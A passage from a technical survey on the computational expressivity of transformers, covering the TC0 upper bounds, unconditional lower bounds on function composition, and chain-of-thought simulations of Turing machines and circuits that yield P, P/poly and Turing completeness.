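Kolaitis and Sengupta note in their 2026 survey that it is unknown whether TC0 equals P. It is not even known whether TC0 equals NP, although equality would mean that constant-depth circuits could solve SAT and that P equals NP. Few theorists consider this plausible, but a transformer limit that assumes TC0 ≠ P or TC0 ≠ NP still depends on a conjecture.

It is hard to prove that a problem lies outside TC0, even when the problem has an obvious layered structure. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) studies recursive majority, in which each node of a tree outputs the majority of its children's values. With three children per node and n leaves, the tree has log3 n levels, so the problem is in NC1. Proving that it is outside TC0 would therefore prove the conjecture that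 the two classes differ.

Such a proof exists for monotone threshold circuits, which have no negated inputs or negative weights. For every t of at least 2, some tree with t alternating levels of AND and OR gates needs exponential size, exp(n^Ω(1/t)), in monotone threshold circuits of depth t − 1. The result also holds for majority trees, because a three-input majority gate computes the AND of two inputs when the third is 0 and their OR when the third is 1. But transformers have negative weights, and Liu and colleagues add that general threshold circuits can compute these hard functions at much smaller depth, so the monotone result gives little reason to expect the same limit for transformers.

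The best lower bounds for general threshold circuits are far too weak to prove that a transformer cannot solve a given problem. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) cites bounds of n^(1+c^(−d)) wires for depth d, where c is a constant greater than 1. If c were 2, the bound for depth 10 and n = one million would exceed n by only 1.4 percent. Simulating a single attention layer already takes on the order of n² wires, which is more than these bounds require.

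Some much harder problems are provably excluded, such as computing the permanent of a square matrix. The permanent is the sum, over all ways of choosing one entry from each row and column, of the product of the chosen entries. If the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and each entry is 1 if the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job. Computing the permanent is complete for #P, the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP. Allender proved in 1999 that DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 circuits cannot do it.

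No log-precision transformer can correctly answer, in one forward pass, every question of the form "what is the k-th bit of this matrix's permanent?" Merrill and Sabharwal first listed the permanent as excluded only if TC0 ≠ #P. Their later proof showed that the circuits simulating the transformer can be made DLOGTIME-uniform, so Allender's theorem applies and the condition is no longer needed.

Merrill and Sabharwal's list also includes planning, the problem of finding actions that lead from a starting situation to a goal. Its general propositional form is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. By a classical theorem, polynomial memory is strictly more powerful than logarithmic memory, so this form of planning is outside L and therefore outside TC0. But PSPACE contains all of NP, and #P-complete problems are at least as hard as SAT, so these results do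 not show that any problem in the table above is outside TC0.

### Parity under hard attention

Restricting attention makes unconditional proofs possible for much easier problems. In 2020, Hahn proved that transformers with hard attention cannot recognize PARITY or the language of correctly nested brackets. His proof fixes a small share of the input bits so that the attention heads no longer respond to most of the others. The output then depends on only a few of the remaining bits, whereas PARITY depends on all of them.

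Hao, Angluin and Frank proved in 2022 that transformers with unique hard attention can recognize only languages in AC0. PARITY is not in AC0, so these transformers cannot compute it with any fixed number of layers, and this result does not depend on any conjecture. The same holds for softmax transformers with constant precision that round after every addition.

Hahn's limits do not extend to softmax attention with log precision. Chen and colleagues point out that two softmax layers are enough to recognize both of Hahn's languages. Even where the limits apply, they require inputs that Peng and colleagues consider unrealistically long. PARITY therefore does not show a limit on what a standard transformer can express, although trained models may still fail to learn it.

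### Function composition with one layer

Another group of unconditional results measures how much information attention can pass between positions. Peng and colleagues consider prompts that list the values of two functions g and f, for example people's mothers and people's professions. The question asks for f(g(x)), such as the profession of John's mother. They prove that one layer cannot answer all such questions if

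H(d + 1)p < n log n,

where H is the number of attention heads, d is the length of each head's output, p is the number of bits per number, and n is here the number of possible inputs to each function.

The proof uses a game with three people. Faye knows f and x, Grace knows g and x, and Xavier knows only x. Faye and Grace each send a message to Xavier, who must name f(g(x)), but they cannot communicate with each other. Grace can send g(x). Faye does not know g(x), so her message has to work for every value it might have. There are n^n possible functions f, so if Faye sends fewer than n log n bits, two of them must produce the same message. These two functions differ at some input z, and if g(x) = z, Xavier cannot tell which answer is correct.

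Faye, Grace and Xavier could use a transformer layer to play this game. The output of an attention head at the query position is one sum over all tokens divided by another. Faye can compute the part of each sum that comes from the tokens describing f, and Grace can do the same for g. For each head, Faye sends Xavier d numbers for the numerator and one for the denominator. At p bits per number, that is H(d + 1)p bits for all H heads. Xavier adds Faye's and Grace's parts, divides, and completes the layer's computation. If H(d + 1)p is less than n log n, the layer cannot always compose functions correctly, because the game cannot always be won with so few bits from Faye.

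For a layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, as in GPT-3, H(d + 1)p is 198,144, so the theorem applies to functions with more than about 14,350 possible inputs. A prompt that lists two such functions needs at least 28,700 facts, far more than fit in GPT-3's 2,048 tokens, though current models accept prompts long enough to hold them. The theorem also gives a minimum error rate for random functions, which is about 18.5 percent for this layer and functions with 30,000 possible inputs.

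Actual layers may fail much sooner than this bound implies, because the proof lets Faye and Grace encode their messages in any way, whereas attention can send only particular weighted sums. Peng and colleagues regard this as a general weakness of such lower bounds, which tend to overestimate what the limited system can do.

*Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) shows that even with unlimited precision, one layer cannot compose functions if the length of its vectors and the number of neurons in its output network grow more slowly than every power of n. Counting message bits would prove nothing in this case. Peng and colleagues also describe a result of Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky that one layer can find pairs of numbers in a list that add up to zero modulo a large number, but a small layer cannot find triples that do.

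*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) examines whether additional layers would remove such limits or whether the limits come from softmax attention itself. Two layers are enough to compose two functions. The first retrieves g(x), and the second uses it to look up f(g(x)). The one-layer theorems therefore have little bearing on deployed models, which have dozens of layers.

### L-step composition with L layers

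Chen and colleagues proved the first unconditional lower bound for decoders with any fixed number of layers. Their task, L-step composition, consists of a starting value z_0, functions z_1, ..., z_L and a query w = (w_1, ..., w_(L−1)). The required answer is i_L, where

i_1 = z_1(z_0), i_2 = z_2(w_1, i_1), ..., i_L = z_L(w_(L−1), i_(L−1)).

For L = 2, z_0 could be a person, z_1 a table listing each person's city, z_2 a table of the weather by day and city, and w_1 a day. If Ann lives in Lyon and it rains there on Tuesday, the answer for Ann and Tuesday is "rain".

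The prompt lists these items in reverse order: the weather table, the table of cities, Ann, and finally Tuesday. Because a decoder's tokens cannot attend to later ones, the weather table's tokens cannot receive information about Ann, her city or the day. Only the last position can attend to the whole prompt, and each lookup there needs the result of the one before. With L + 1 layers and one head per layer, the last position can retrieve z_0 in the first layer and one more value in each later layer.

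The theorem states that an L-layer decoder cannot solve the task if

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where n is again the number of input tokens. For a fixed model with log precision, the left side grows like log n and the right side like a power of n, so the condition holds once n is large enough. Every fixed decoder thus fails at some composition task, with no conjecture needed. The task is nevertheless in TC0, because a constant-depth circuit can carry out any fixed number of lookups. The theorem reveals a limit that the TC0 bound does not. It also yields the first unconditional proof that a chain of thought helps, since a one-layer decoder can solve the task by writing down the intermediate values.

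#### The communication argument

The proof extends the game with Faye, Grace and Xavier to one round per layer. Player L holds z_L, the first table in the prompt, and so on down to player 0, who holds z_0. A final player holds w and must give the answer. In each round, every player shows all its information to the players whose inputs come earlier in the prompt. Each earlier player replies with at most 2Hdp bits per token of the asking player's input, which is enough to convey its part of the attention sums. The earlier players then forget what they saw, because in a decoder no information flows from later positions to earlier ones.

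Chen and colleagues build, round by round, a large set of tables that the later players cannot tell apart. After round ℓ, many combinations of the tables z_ℓ, ..., z_L have produced the same messages to all players later in the prompt. The messages are short compared with the tables, which forces many tables to share the same messages.

The main difficulty is keeping this set large in the next round. The players after z_ℓ have received the same messages for every remaining candidate for z_ℓ, and the players before it retain nothing about z_ℓ, so the next messages between these two groups are also the same for every candidate. This avoids fixing the messages separately for each candidate, which would eliminate too many of the other tables. The remaining candidates still lead to many different intermediate values i_ℓ, so the later players cannot predict which table entry will matter.

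After L rounds, the final player has received the same messages for a large set of possible tables z_L, so it must give the same answer for all of them. For that answer to always be correct, the tables would have to agree on every entry the question could reach, that is, for every w_(L−1) and every possible i_(L−1). The set is too large for all its tables to agree on so many entries, so the final player answers at least one input incorrectly.

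#### Why the proof does not cover encoders

An encoder's positions can also attend to later ones, so one layer can copy w to every position. Each later layer can then double the number of lookups combined at each table entry. An encoder can therefore solve L-step composition with at most 2 log2 L + 1 layers. For L = 1,024, that is 21 layers, whereas a decoder that stays small as n grows needs 1,025.

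A similar lower bound for encoders on some other task would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. Chen and colleagues show that an encoder with 6L layers can simulate any depth-L circuit of symmetric gates, which are gates whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are 1. For a circuit with s wires, the simulation needs Hdp of order (s/n)², with weights that may differ between positions. A proof that 18-layer encoders need Hdp of at least n^ε for some task would therefore show that symmetric circuits of depth 3 need about n^(1+ε/2) wires for that task. No one has proved a non-trivial lower bound even for depth-3 circuits with O(n) wires. The decoder proof avoids this obstacle because it relies on earlier positions receiving nothing from later ones.

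#### What the size condition means

For L = 2 and an input of one million tokens, the exponent 2^(−8) is 1/256, and 1,000,000^(1/256) is about 1.06, so the theorem applies only if Hdp is at most 1.06. Chen and colleagues assume at least log n bits of precision, which is about 20 bits here. Even a model with one head and vectors of length one would then have an Hdp of about 20, so the theorem excludes no real model at this length. Each additional layer divides the exponent by 16, which makes the condition even harder to meet.

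The inputs in the proof are correspondingly long. For L = 2 and Hdp = 20, the largest table alone has more than 10^280 entries. The theorem proves that extra layers make decoders more powerful as n grows without bound, but it does not imply that they would fail on any prompt that could exist.

A much stronger bound holds for state-space models, a family of linear recurrent networks that includes Mamba. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) proves that an L-layer model needs d²p of order N/L³ to compose L + 3 functions, where N is the size of the functions and d is the size of the model's state. For L = 2, this requirement grows in proportion to N instead of its 256th root. When N is one million, it is 125,000, up to an unspecified constant factor.

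No comparable bound is known for transformers, even for simpler chains of lookups in which each function takes only the previous result. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* proves a lower bound on the number of layers for such chains, but only for transformers with restricted attention patterns.

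## How a chain of thought simulates a sequential computation

A forward pass can compute only as many sequential steps as its fixed number of layers allows, and a chain of thought removes this limit. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so a result from the last layer returns to the first layer and the computation can continue.

Each pass adds only one token from a fixed vocabulary, so it records only a constant number of bits. Later passes can also attend to the vectors at earlier positions, but these vectors depend only on the tokens. To carry out a long computation, a transformer must therefore record it in small pieces and retrieve the right ones when it needs them. There are two main ways to do this, one for Turing machines and one for circuits.

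### Decoding with t(n) intermediate tokens

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, give a formal definition. Let f be the function that a transformer computes from a string of tokens to the next token. Starting from an input x, the model produces the strings

f⁰(x) = x, fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)),

where the dot means appending a token. The transformer accepts an input of length n if the last token after t(n) steps is a special "accept" token. CoT(t(n)) is the set of languages that some transformer recognizes in this way. The same transformer must work for every n, and only the number of steps grows. Each number in the model has O(log(n + t(n))) bits, enough to name any position in the input or the chain of thought. If t(n) is a polynomial, this is still O(log n).

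Under this definition, the model always produces the same token from the same string, but deployed models often sample the next token from a probability distribution. In 2024, Nowak and colleagues extended the theory to models that sample by relating them to probabilistic Turing machines.

### One token for each step of a Turing machine

A Turing machine has a finite set of states and one or more tapes, which are rows of cells that each hold one symbol. A head on each tape reads and writes one cell at a time. At every step, a fixed table of rules determines the new state, the symbols to write and the direction each head moves, based on the current state and the symbols under the heads. Merrill and Sabharwal's machines have a read-only input tape, some work tapes and an output tape, and every head moves one cell left or right at each step.

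The tapes can become too long to fit in one vector, so the transformer records only what changed at each step. Each token encodes the new state, the symbols written and the head moves for one step. The machine has only finitely many such combinations, so a fixed vocabulary is enough. To find what a cell contains, the model looks for the latest step that wrote to it.

For example, suppose a machine reads a string of bits and keeps two parities on its work tape. Cell 0 holds the parity of the first, third and fifth bits, and cell 1 holds the parity of the second and fourth. The machine alternates between state A, with the work head on cell 0, and state B, with the head on cell 1. In both states it writes the XOR of the input bit and the symbol in the cell, treating a blank as 0. On the input 10111, it runs as follows.

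| Step | State | Input bit | Work cell | Symbol in the cell | Latest write to the cell | Token: new state, symbol written, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | blank | none | B, 1, +1 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 1 | blank | none | A, 0, −1 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 | step 1 | B, 0, +1 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 1 | 0 | step 2 | A, 1, −1 |
| 5 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | step 3 | B, 1, +1 |

The tokens also record the input head's moves, which the table omits because they are always +1. At step 6 the machine reaches the end of the input and halts.

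To write the token for step 5, the model must first determine that the work head is on cell 0 and that this cell contains 0. The first four tokens do not include either fact directly. They contain two writes to cell 0, a 1 at step 1 and a 0 at step 3, and the model must use the later one.

#### Finding the head

If a tape head starts on cell 0, its position h is the sum of its moves. An attention head can average the moves by giving equal weight to all i earlier tokens and using each token's move as the value, with 0 for tokens that record no move. The result is the sum of the earlier moves divided by i. The model then adds or subtracts 1/i for the current token's move, which gives h/i. It gets 1/i from another attention head, whose value is 1 at the first token and 0 everywhere else.

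The model now has h/i, but i is different at every position. Suppose the example has a start token before the five bits and a token for the initial state after them. When the model simulates step 2, there are seven earlier positions, so cell 1 appears as 1/7. At step 4 there are nine, so it appears as 1/9. A lookup that compared these two numbers directly would not recognize them as the same cell.

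#### The layer-norm hash

Merrill and Sabharwal solve this problem with layer normalization, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry and, in their definition, divides the result by its length. They apply it to the vector (h/i, 1/i, −h/i, −1/i). The average is already zero, and dividing by the length cancels i, which leaves

φ(h) = (h, 1, −h, −1) / √(2h² + 2).

They call this vector the layer-norm hash of h. In the example, cell 1 becomes (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 at both step 2 and step 4.

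The model uses the hash of the current cell as a query and the hashes at earlier positions as keys. For cells q and k, the match score is

φ(q) · φ(k) = (qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)).

The score is 1 exactly when q and k are equal, because (q² + 1)(k² + 1) equals (qk + 1)² + (q − k)². For q = k = 3, the score is 10/√100 = 1. For q = 3 and k = 4, it is 13/√170, or about 0.997.

At step 5 of the example, steps 1 and 3 both match cell 0 with a score of 1. To choose the later one, the model subtracts a small penalty from each score, and the penalty shrinks from one position to the next. It is based on the expression

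6 / (i(i − 1)(i − 2)(i − 3)),

which one attention layer can compute by combining 1/i, 1/(i − 1), 1/(i − 2) and 1/(i − 3). Merrill and Sabharwal divide this by 100 to keep it below 1/(2i⁴), so that the penalty can decide between exact matches but can't make a wrong cell win.

If the machine has never visited the cell, no earlier position matches exactly. The model detects this by retrieving the hash along with the symbol. If the retrieved hash differs from the one in the query, the model treats the cell as blank.

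#### Applying the rules

The model reads the input tape with a similar lookup, which matches the input head's position against the positions of the input tokens. It now has the state and the symbol under each head. These have finitely many combinations, so a feedforward block can store the machine's table of rules and produce the next token. After the machine halts, the model copies the contents of the output tape, which takes one more token for a yes-or-no question.

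Each step of the machine takes one forward pass, and the number of layers does not depend on the length of the input or of the computation. If TIME(t(n)) is the class of languages that a Turing machine with several tapes can decide in O(t(n)) steps, then for any t(n) that is at most polynomial,

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)).

### What the narrow margin demands

The match scores of neighboring cells get closer together as the cell numbers grow. The hash of cell number h depends only on the direction of the vector (h, 1), which hardly changes from one large h to the next. The correct cell's score exceeds its neighbor's by about 0.003 for cells 3 and 4, by 5 billionths for cells 100 and 101, and by half a trillionth for cells 1,000 and 1,001. In general, the difference is about 1/(2h⁴).

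Hard attention works with any lead in score, but softmax attention would give cell 3 only 0.3 percent more weight than cell 4. Larger entries in the query and key matrices can widen this difference by multiplying the scores, but giving cell 1,000 a hundred times the weight of its neighbor would require a factor of about 9 trillion. The factor needed for cell h grows like h⁴, so no fixed set of parameters works for computations of every length.

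The numbers must also be precise enough to represent the difference. For cell 1,000 this takes about 41 binary places. The requirement grows like log h, so log precision can meet it, but ordinary number formats soon fall short. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) computes where the lookup first fails if the model rounds the hashes. In bfloat16, the hash of 7 matches the hash of 6 better than it matches itself, so the model reads the wrong cell. The standard 16-bit format fails at cell 8, the 32-bit format at cell 61 and the 64-bit format at cell 7,875.

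Log precision was a cautious assumption in the proof that a forward pass fits in TC0, but this construction relies in part on the extra precision.

### Polynomially many steps give exactly P

A Turing machine can also simulate a transformer that writes a chain of thought. For each attention head in each layer, it keeps one tape with the keys of all positions so far and another with their values. At each new position, it goes through the layers as follows:

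1. It computes the query, key and value, and adds the key and value to their tapes.
2. It goes through the stored pairs of keys and values. For each pair, it computes the attention weight from the query and the key, multiplies the value by it and adds the result to a running total.
3. It divides by the sum of the weights and applies the feedforward block.

After the last layer, the machine works out the next token and moves on to the next position.

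There are n + t(n) positions, and at each one the machine goes through at most n + t(n) pairs for every head. The numbers of heads and layers are fixed, so it handles O(n² + t(n)²) pairs in total. Adding and multiplying numbers with O(log(n + t(n))) bits takes time polynomial in that number of bits. Together with the simulation in the other direction, this gives

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²),

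where the last class allows extra logarithmic factors.

With n³ intermediate tokens, for example, a transformer can solve every problem that a Turing machine solves in n³ steps, and none that needs much more than n⁶ steps. Because the square of a polynomial is also a polynomial, transformers that can use any polynomial number of intermediate tokens solve exactly the problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal describe this as the first exact match, to their knowledge, between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class.

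P includes circuit evaluation, directed connectivity and the five-cup problem, none of which a single forward pass can solve unless TC0 equals a larger class. With a chain of thought, the model can solve the five-cup problem by writing down the arrangement after every move. Some polynomial-time algorithms are still too slow to use. On an input of 10,000 tokens, an algorithm that takes n³ steps would need a trillion intermediate tokens.

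The upper bound applies to ordinary softmax transformers with log precision, so they can't solve problems outside P with polynomially many tokens. The proof that transformers can solve every problem in P is less certain to apply to ordinary transformers, because the hash it uses requires idealized attention and normalization.

### One token for each gate of a circuit

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) simulate a circuit instead of a Turing machine. They number the circuit's inputs and gates so that each gate comes after everything it depends on. The model then writes one gate's value per token, in this order.

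The position encodings store the circuit's wiring. Each one contains its position's number, the type of the next gate and the position numbers of that gate's two inputs. Attention retrieves the values of these inputs, and a feedforward block applies AND, OR or NOT. The XOR circuit from the first section has five gates, so the model needs five tokens. For x = 1 and y = 0, the input takes up positions 1 and 2, and the computation continues as follows.

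| Current position | Token there | Next gate, from the position encoding | Token the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | NOT of position 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | NOT of position 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | AND of positions 1 and 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | AND of positions 2 and 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | OR of positions 5 and 6 | 1 |

The last token is the circuit's output. This works for a circuit of any depth because once the model has written a gate's value, that value is an ordinary input to the next forward pass, no matter how many gates were needed to compute it.

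This lookup has a much wider margin than the layer-norm hash because it uses binary addresses written with −1 and 1. A 16-digit address scores 16 against itself and at most 14 against any other. The margin is always at least 2, however many positions there are, so softmax attention can pick out the right position, and each number needs only a constant number of bits. However, the length of the address vectors grows like log n.

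Li and colleagues get exact results from softmax by making the attention scores so large that rounding turns the attention weights into zeros and ones. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that the same transformer can therefore fail if its activations are too precise.

#### Why the circuit construction reaches P/poly

Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for each input length n. The position encodings can then describe any polynomial-size circuit, even one that no algorithm could find. With polynomially many tokens, such transformers can solve every problem in P/poly. They can't solve any others, because a polynomial-size circuit can compute each forward pass, and connecting polynomially many of these circuits gives one that is still polynomial in size.

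P/poly includes undecidable problems, such as the halting example from the first section. A transformer can solve them because its position encodings can contain the right circuit for each input length n. The extra power comes from the information supplied in the encodings, since the chain of thought only evaluates the circuit.

Merrill and Sabharwal use one set of weights for all input lengths and require any position encodings to be quick to compute. A single Turing machine can therefore simulate the model at every length, which keeps it within P. Li and colleagues' construction would also give P if one efficient algorithm had to produce the position encodings for all lengths. Their construction can also simulate Turing machines with slightly more tokens than steps, because a machine that runs for T steps has a circuit with about T log T gates.

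#### What each token is worth

Writing one gate per token uses only a small part of what a forward pass can compute. Li and colleagues also show that, if the vectors can have polynomial length and the numbers O(log n) bits, transformers with T(n) intermediate tokens solve exactly the same problems as circuits with about T(n) + 1 gates, where each gate may compute any function in TC0. With no intermediate tokens, the circuit has one such gate, so the transformers solve exactly the problems in TC0.

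Longer vectors do not let a model solve more problems if the number of tokens can be any polynomial, because simulating ordinary gates is already enough to reach P/poly. But Li and colleagues prove that for every fixed k, models with nᵏ tokens can solve strictly more problems if their vectors have polynomial instead of logarithmic length.

### The idealizations in the Turing machine simulation

Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation differs from ordinary transformers in three ways. First, it uses average hard attention instead of softmax. Second, it uses a strict causal mask, so a position can attend only to earlier positions and not to itself. Without this mask, attention meant to retrieve the last write to a position's cell would always retrieve the position itself, as the latest exact match. Third, it uses projected pre-norm. Standard models normalize the whole vector at the start of each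 attention or feedforward step, while projected pre-norm applies a matrix first so that the model can normalize only the few entries that form the hash.

Li and colleagues need none of these, although they leave layer normalization out of their main definition. Their construction uses softmax attention and an ordinary causal mask, but its vectors and position encodings depend on n.

Brösamle and Eckstein also use softmax attention, an ordinary mask and rounded numbers, but they simulate a Turing machine without storing a circuit in the position encodings. Before the conversion to softmax, the vectors in their construction contain only −1, 0 and 1, and positions are binary addresses of r digits. The model regularly writes out the head positions in binary and, between these records, adds up the moves one layer at a time. It then finds the last write to a cell by binary search, determining one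 digit of the address per layer. After each attention layer, an extra feedforward block resets any entry within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 to that value, so that small errors from softmax and rounding do not accumulate.

The simulation requires a model whose number of layers and vector length grow with the logarithm of the longest computation it must handle. A fixed model therefore works only up to some maximum length, which can be large. Brösamle and Eckstein estimate that 96 layers, as in GPT-3, allow contexts of up to 65,536 tokens and at least about 8,000 steps of the machine. Rounding the attention weights to bfloat16 would cause no problem until the context reached about 10^38 tokens.

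They also analyze a variant in which the model sometimes writes a summary of the machine's state, head positions and tapes, deletes everything before it and continues from the summary. The context then needs to be only about as long as the tapes, even if the machine runs for much longer. The number of layers grows with the logarithm of the machine's memory use rather than of its running time. Yang and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result for hard attention with log precision.

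### Unbounded steps and Turing completeness

The class CoT(t(n)) fixes the number of tokens in advance, but many Turing machines have no known limit on their running time, and some never halt. To simulate every Turing machine, a transformer must be able to keep writing tokens for as long as necessary. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that this requires a different acceptance rule, under which the model stops and accepts if it ever writes a special token. If it never does, it may run forever. A type of transformer that can simulate every Turing machine in this way is called Turing-complete. No algorithm can determine in general whether such a model will stop.

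Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic gave the basic construction in *Attention is Turing Complete* (2021). Their transformer produces one output for each step of a Turing machine, containing the state, the symbols written and the head moves. A separate encoder reads the input, and the model uses hard attention with a nonstandard score and position encodings that contain i, 1/i and 1/i² for position i. Merrill and Sabharwal adapted the construction to decoders. Layer normalization prevents a decoder from storing unbounded values such as i, so they replaced these encodings with the layer-norm hash, and their version works even without position encodings.

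In 2020, Bhattamishra and colleagues used a different method to prove that transformers are Turing complete. Their transformer simulates a recurrent network that stores the whole tape in the digits of its numbers, which requires about as many bits of precision as the tape has cells. Storing the history in tokens reduces this to a logarithmic number of bits.

All these proofs use hard attention. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves the result for softmax attention in a model of fixed size. The proof avoids having to find one cell among many by simulating a counter machine, which has a finite set of states and a few counters instead of a tape. At each step, the machine can add to or subtract from the counters and test whether any is zero. Marvin Minsky showed that counter machines can compute anything a Turing machine can.

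Softmax attention is well suited to counting. Each token represents one transition of the counter machine, and a counter's value depends only on how often each transition has occurred. If one transition adds 1 to a counter and another subtracts 1, the counter is zero when both have occurred equally often. Uniform attention can compare the two counts without retrieving any particular token.

This is enough for Turing completeness on inputs made up of a single repeated letter, but not on arbitrary strings, because the counts don't preserve the order of the letters. For example, Jiang and colleagues show that their counting programs can't recognize palindromes. They therefore add relative position encodings, which change an attention score according to the positions of the two tokens. With these, the model can turn the input string into a number and load it into a counter. The construction is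 still partly idealized, because it multiplies attention scores by log n and some units in its feedforward blocks jump directly from 0 to 1.

The drawback of using counter machines is that they can be exponentially slower than Turing machines. Brösamle and Eckstein compare the resources the different constructions need to simulate t steps of a Turing machine.

| Construction | Attention | Tokens for t steps | What grows with the longest computation allowed |
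|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic | Hard | About t | Precision, like log t |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Average hard | About t | Precision, like log t |
| Li and colleagues | Softmax with rounding | About t log t | Vector length, like log t, and the position encodings that hold the circuit |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax with rounding | About t | Layers and vector length, like log t |
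| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | Exponential in t | Precision, in proportion to t |

An exponential slowdown does not affect Turing completeness, which allows any number of tokens. The equality with P allows only polynomially many, and with such a slowdown a computation of polynomial length could require exponentially many. None of the constructions in the table shows that a softmax transformer of fixed size can solve every problem in P with polynomially many tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal prove this only for transformers with hard attention, and the efficient softmax constructions need models that grow with the computation.

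## How many steps a problem needs

The class CoT(t(n)) bounds the number of intermediate tokens in terms of the input length n, much as TIME(t(n)) bounds the number of Turing machine steps. Polynomially many tokens are enough for every problem in P, but the polynomial can have a high degree, such as n¹⁰⁰, and each token requires a forward pass. The problems a model can solve with a shorter chain depend on how the number of tokens grows with n.

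### Logarithmically many steps

A chain of O(log n) tokens adds almost nothing to a single forward pass, because a shallow circuit can try all possible chains at once. Li and colleagues explain that a vocabulary of V tokens allows V^T chains of length T. If T is c log2 n, there are n^(c log2 V) chains, which is polynomial in n because V is fixed. For n = 1,000, ten steps allow 1,024 chains with two possible tokens and about 10^47 with a vocabulary of 50,000. No one could build a circuit that large, but its size is still polynomial in n, at roughly n^16.

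For each candidate chain, the circuit contains one copy of the forward pass per token. Each copy checks that the model would generate its token after the preceding ones. The candidate chain supplies those preceding tokens, so all the copies can run in parallel and the depth stays constant. Exactly one chain passes every check, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer. So if a single forward pass is in TC0, a chain of logarithmic length is too. With constant precision and rounding after every addition, both are in AC0.

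Merrill and Sabharwal had proved only that logarithmic chains stay in L. A machine can store the t(n) tokens written so far and compute each forward pass in logarithmic memory, so

CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n),

where SPACE(s(n)) is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve with O(s(n)) tape cells. This left open whether logarithmic chains could solve L-complete problems. Li and colleagues' tighter bound rules that out unless TC0 equals L.

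The enumeration requires a fixed vocabulary and a chain of O(log n) tokens. With log² n tokens, the number of possible chains grows faster than any polynomial, so the argument no longer works.

### Linearly many steps

A transformer can recognize every regular language if it generates about one token per input symbol. A regular language is one that a finite automaton can recognize by reading a string once, with a fixed number of states as its only memory. The transformer writes the automaton's state after each symbol, which takes n + 1 steps for an input of n symbols in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction. The five-cup problem is an example with 120 states, and it is NC1-complete, so a chain of thought whose length grows linearly with the input can solve an NC1-complete problem.

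Linear chains also cover everything a Turing machine can do in linear time. A Turing machine can simulate them in roughly n² steps with linear memory, so they can't solve problems that require more time or memory than that. The memory limit means they can recognize only context-sensitive languages, which are those a nondeterministic Turing machine can recognize in linear memory.

The time limit matters for context-free languages, which describe nested structures such as matching brackets and the syntax of many programming languages. The fastest known general algorithms for recognizing them take as long as multiplying two n × n matrices, currently about n^2.37 steps. If chains of linear length could recognize all context-free languages, simulating the transformer would give a faster algorithm.

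A transformer can solve directed graph connectivity with a chain of O(n²) tokens. Depth-first search takes linear time on a machine that can jump to any memory cell, and a Turing machine, which must move along its tapes, can simulate that search in O(n²) steps. Merrill and Sabharwal think fewer tokens might be enough.

### More steps solve more problems

Longer chains could in principle stop helping at some point, so that n² tokens would solve everything that n³ tokens solve. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that this never happens. For every ε > 0 and every reasonable function r(n) that is at least n,

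CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε)).

Some problem therefore has a chain of n^1.01 tokens but none of O(n) tokens. The proof does not depend on any unproved conjecture.

Turing machines have a similar time hierarchy theorem, proved by diagonalization. The proof defines a problem by simulating each machine on its own description for a limited time and then giving the opposite answer. No machine that runs within the time limit can solve this problem, because each one gives the wrong answer on its own description. The method requires a universal machine that can simulate any other machine from its description. Le and colleagues avoid it because there is no clear notion of a transformer that simulates another from a description of its layers, heads and weights.

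They instead borrow the result for Turing machines, using the simulations in both directions:

CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t³) ⊆ CoT(t³) ⊆ TIME(t⁹) ⊆ CoT(t⁹).

If CoT(t) and CoT(t⁹) were equal, all the classes between them would be equal too, including TIME(t³) and TIME(t⁹), which would contradict the time hierarchy theorem. This argument separates n steps from n⁹ steps, but simulating a transformer takes too much time for it to separate n from n².

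Suppose that CoT(n) equals CoT(n²), and take any problem that has a chain of n³ tokens. We pad each input of length m with m^1.5 stars at the end, so an input of 100 symbols gets 1,000 stars and has a total length N of 1,100. The original chain of 100³, or one million, tokens is shorter than N², which is 1.21 million. The padded problem is therefore in CoT(n²) and, by assumption, also in CoT(n), so some transformer solves it with O(N) tokens.

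A new transformer can solve the original problem by writing the stars itself and then continuing as the solver for the padded problem would. This takes O(m^1.5) tokens in total, which is less than m². Every problem in CoT(n³) would therefore be in CoT(n²) and so in CoT(n). Repeating the argument extends the equality to n⁵ and then to n⁹, which contradicts the separation above. For ε = 0.01, ten repetitions are enough.

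Most of the proof adapts this argument to a transformer. The stars would distort the original model's attention averages, so the construction has to keep its heads from attending to them. It also has to make the model stop writing stars and start solving the problem at the right position. Le and colleagues use the same idealized attention and normalization as Merrill and Sabharwal. They also use position encodings that contain the input length.

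The padding argument does not work for chains shorter than n. The theorem also leaves open whether n log n tokens can solve more problems than n tokens, and it does not identify any natural problem that needs a long chain.

### Lower bounds for particular problems

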